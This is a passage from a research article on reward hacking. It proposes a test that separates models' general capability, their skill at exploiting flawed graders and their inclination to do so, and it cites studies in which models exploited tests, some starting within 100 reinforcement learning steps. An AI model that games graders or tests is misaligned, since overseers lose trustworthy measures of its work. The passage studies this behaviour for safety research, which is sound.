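The edit changes only the final weights, so the network must already have represented some difference between good and flawed answers. Much of the grader's original weakness was therefore in how it used that information. But GPT-5-mini wrote the flawed answers to the professional questions, so the edited grader may partly be detecting that model's style. Style is probably not the whole explanation, because the grader also gained an average of 2.4 points on a separate benchmark.

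These tests used prepared answers, so they measure weaknesses that a policy might exploit, not whether policies exploit them. In *Reproducing, Analyzing, and Detecting Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning* (2026), policies trained against graders with known biases did not exploit those biases in two settings. The paper suggests this was because the policies too rarely produced the kind of answer the biases favoured.

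### The missing test

To separate the explanations, researchers would need to measure capability, skill at exploiting and inclination in the same models. They would first score many models on a wide range of benchmarks with secure graders, then calculate each model's general level, g, and its residual skills, r₁, r₂ and so on. They would have to leave the exploit tasks out of this calculation, because exploits can distort capability scores.

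The same models would then attempt tasks with several graders, each with planted weaknesses that a program can monitor. Every task would also need a version with those weaknesses fixed, to measure how often each model solves it without exploiting the grader.

Each model would attempt the exploit tasks under different instructions, in separate runs so that an exploit found in one could not carry over to the next. *Reward Hacking as a Transmissible Strategy in Multi-Agent Coding Systems* (2026) has a suitable set of prompts. One asks for exploits to help researchers find faults in the environment. Others permit exploits, describe them neutrally or forbid them.

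When the prompt asks for exploits, differences in willingness should matter much less, and success should mostly reflect skill and the difficulty of the grader. A simple equation for the chance P_mj that model m succeeds against grader j is

logit(P_mj) = βg_m + Σ_k γ_k r_mk − d_j,

where d_j is how hard the grader is to exploit, and β and the γ_k are the weights of general level and of each residual skill. If the grader is also a model, the differences between the policy's scores and the grader's should replace g_m and r_mk, as in the gap formula.

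Let N_mj be the exploit rate under normal instructions and P_mj the success rate when the model is asked to exploit the grader. We can then estimate inclination as logit(N_mj) − logit(P_mj). Suppose two models both exploit a grader 5% of the time under normal instructions, but on request one succeeds 60% of the time and the other 10%. Their estimated inclinations are −3.3 and −0.7, so the first model is much more restrained. Models that refuse the request need separate treatment, because a refusal would otherwise look like lack of skill.

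| Main explanation | Expected result |
|---|---|
| General ability | g predicts success on request, and residual skills add almost nothing |
| Residual skill | Adding residual skills improves predictions for new models |
| Inclination | Models succeed equally often on request but differ under normal instructions |
| Faults in the grader | Most of the variation is between graders, whichever model attempts the task |

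Researchers would have to test these predictions on model families and graders left out of the analysis. For a new grader, they could estimate d_j from a few models and then predict the results for the others. They could also check whether a model's inclination with some graders predicts its inclination with others, though the conflicting rankings on the terminal tasks and ImpossibleBench make that doubtful.

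Ordinary benchmarks might not measure the relevant skill, such as noticing what a checking program leaves out. The residuals would then add nothing to the prediction, even if the skill were real. One solution is to use success on half of the exploit tasks as an additional skill score to predict success on the other half, which should have different graders.

The test would need many more models than existing studies have used. If the general factor explains 40% of the variation in success on request and a residual skill explains another 5%, the test would need about 90 unrelated models to have an 80% chance of detecting that skill at the 5% significance level. With 17 models, it could reliably detect only a partial correlation of about 0.65 or more.

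No published study appears to have carried out the full test. *Reward Hacking Challenges Oversight of Autonomous Research Agents* (Huang, Xu and colleagues, 2026) may come closest. It ran 17 models on research tasks under ordinary instructions and 15 with permission to exploit. Across 16 models, the exploit rate under ordinary instructions had a rank correlation of only 0.11 with a general capability index (95% interval roughly −0.4 to 0.6). But the tasks with permission were mostly different and had higher pass marks, so comparing the two exploit rates does not isolate inclination. The study also did not test whether residual skills improve predictions of the exploit rate.

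When a grader is used in training, researchers would have to repeat the measurements as the policy learns. In Countdown-Code, fine-tuned models that had almost never exploited the tests started to do so within 100 steps of reinforcement learning, so an estimate of inclination made before reinforcement learning could soon be out of date.
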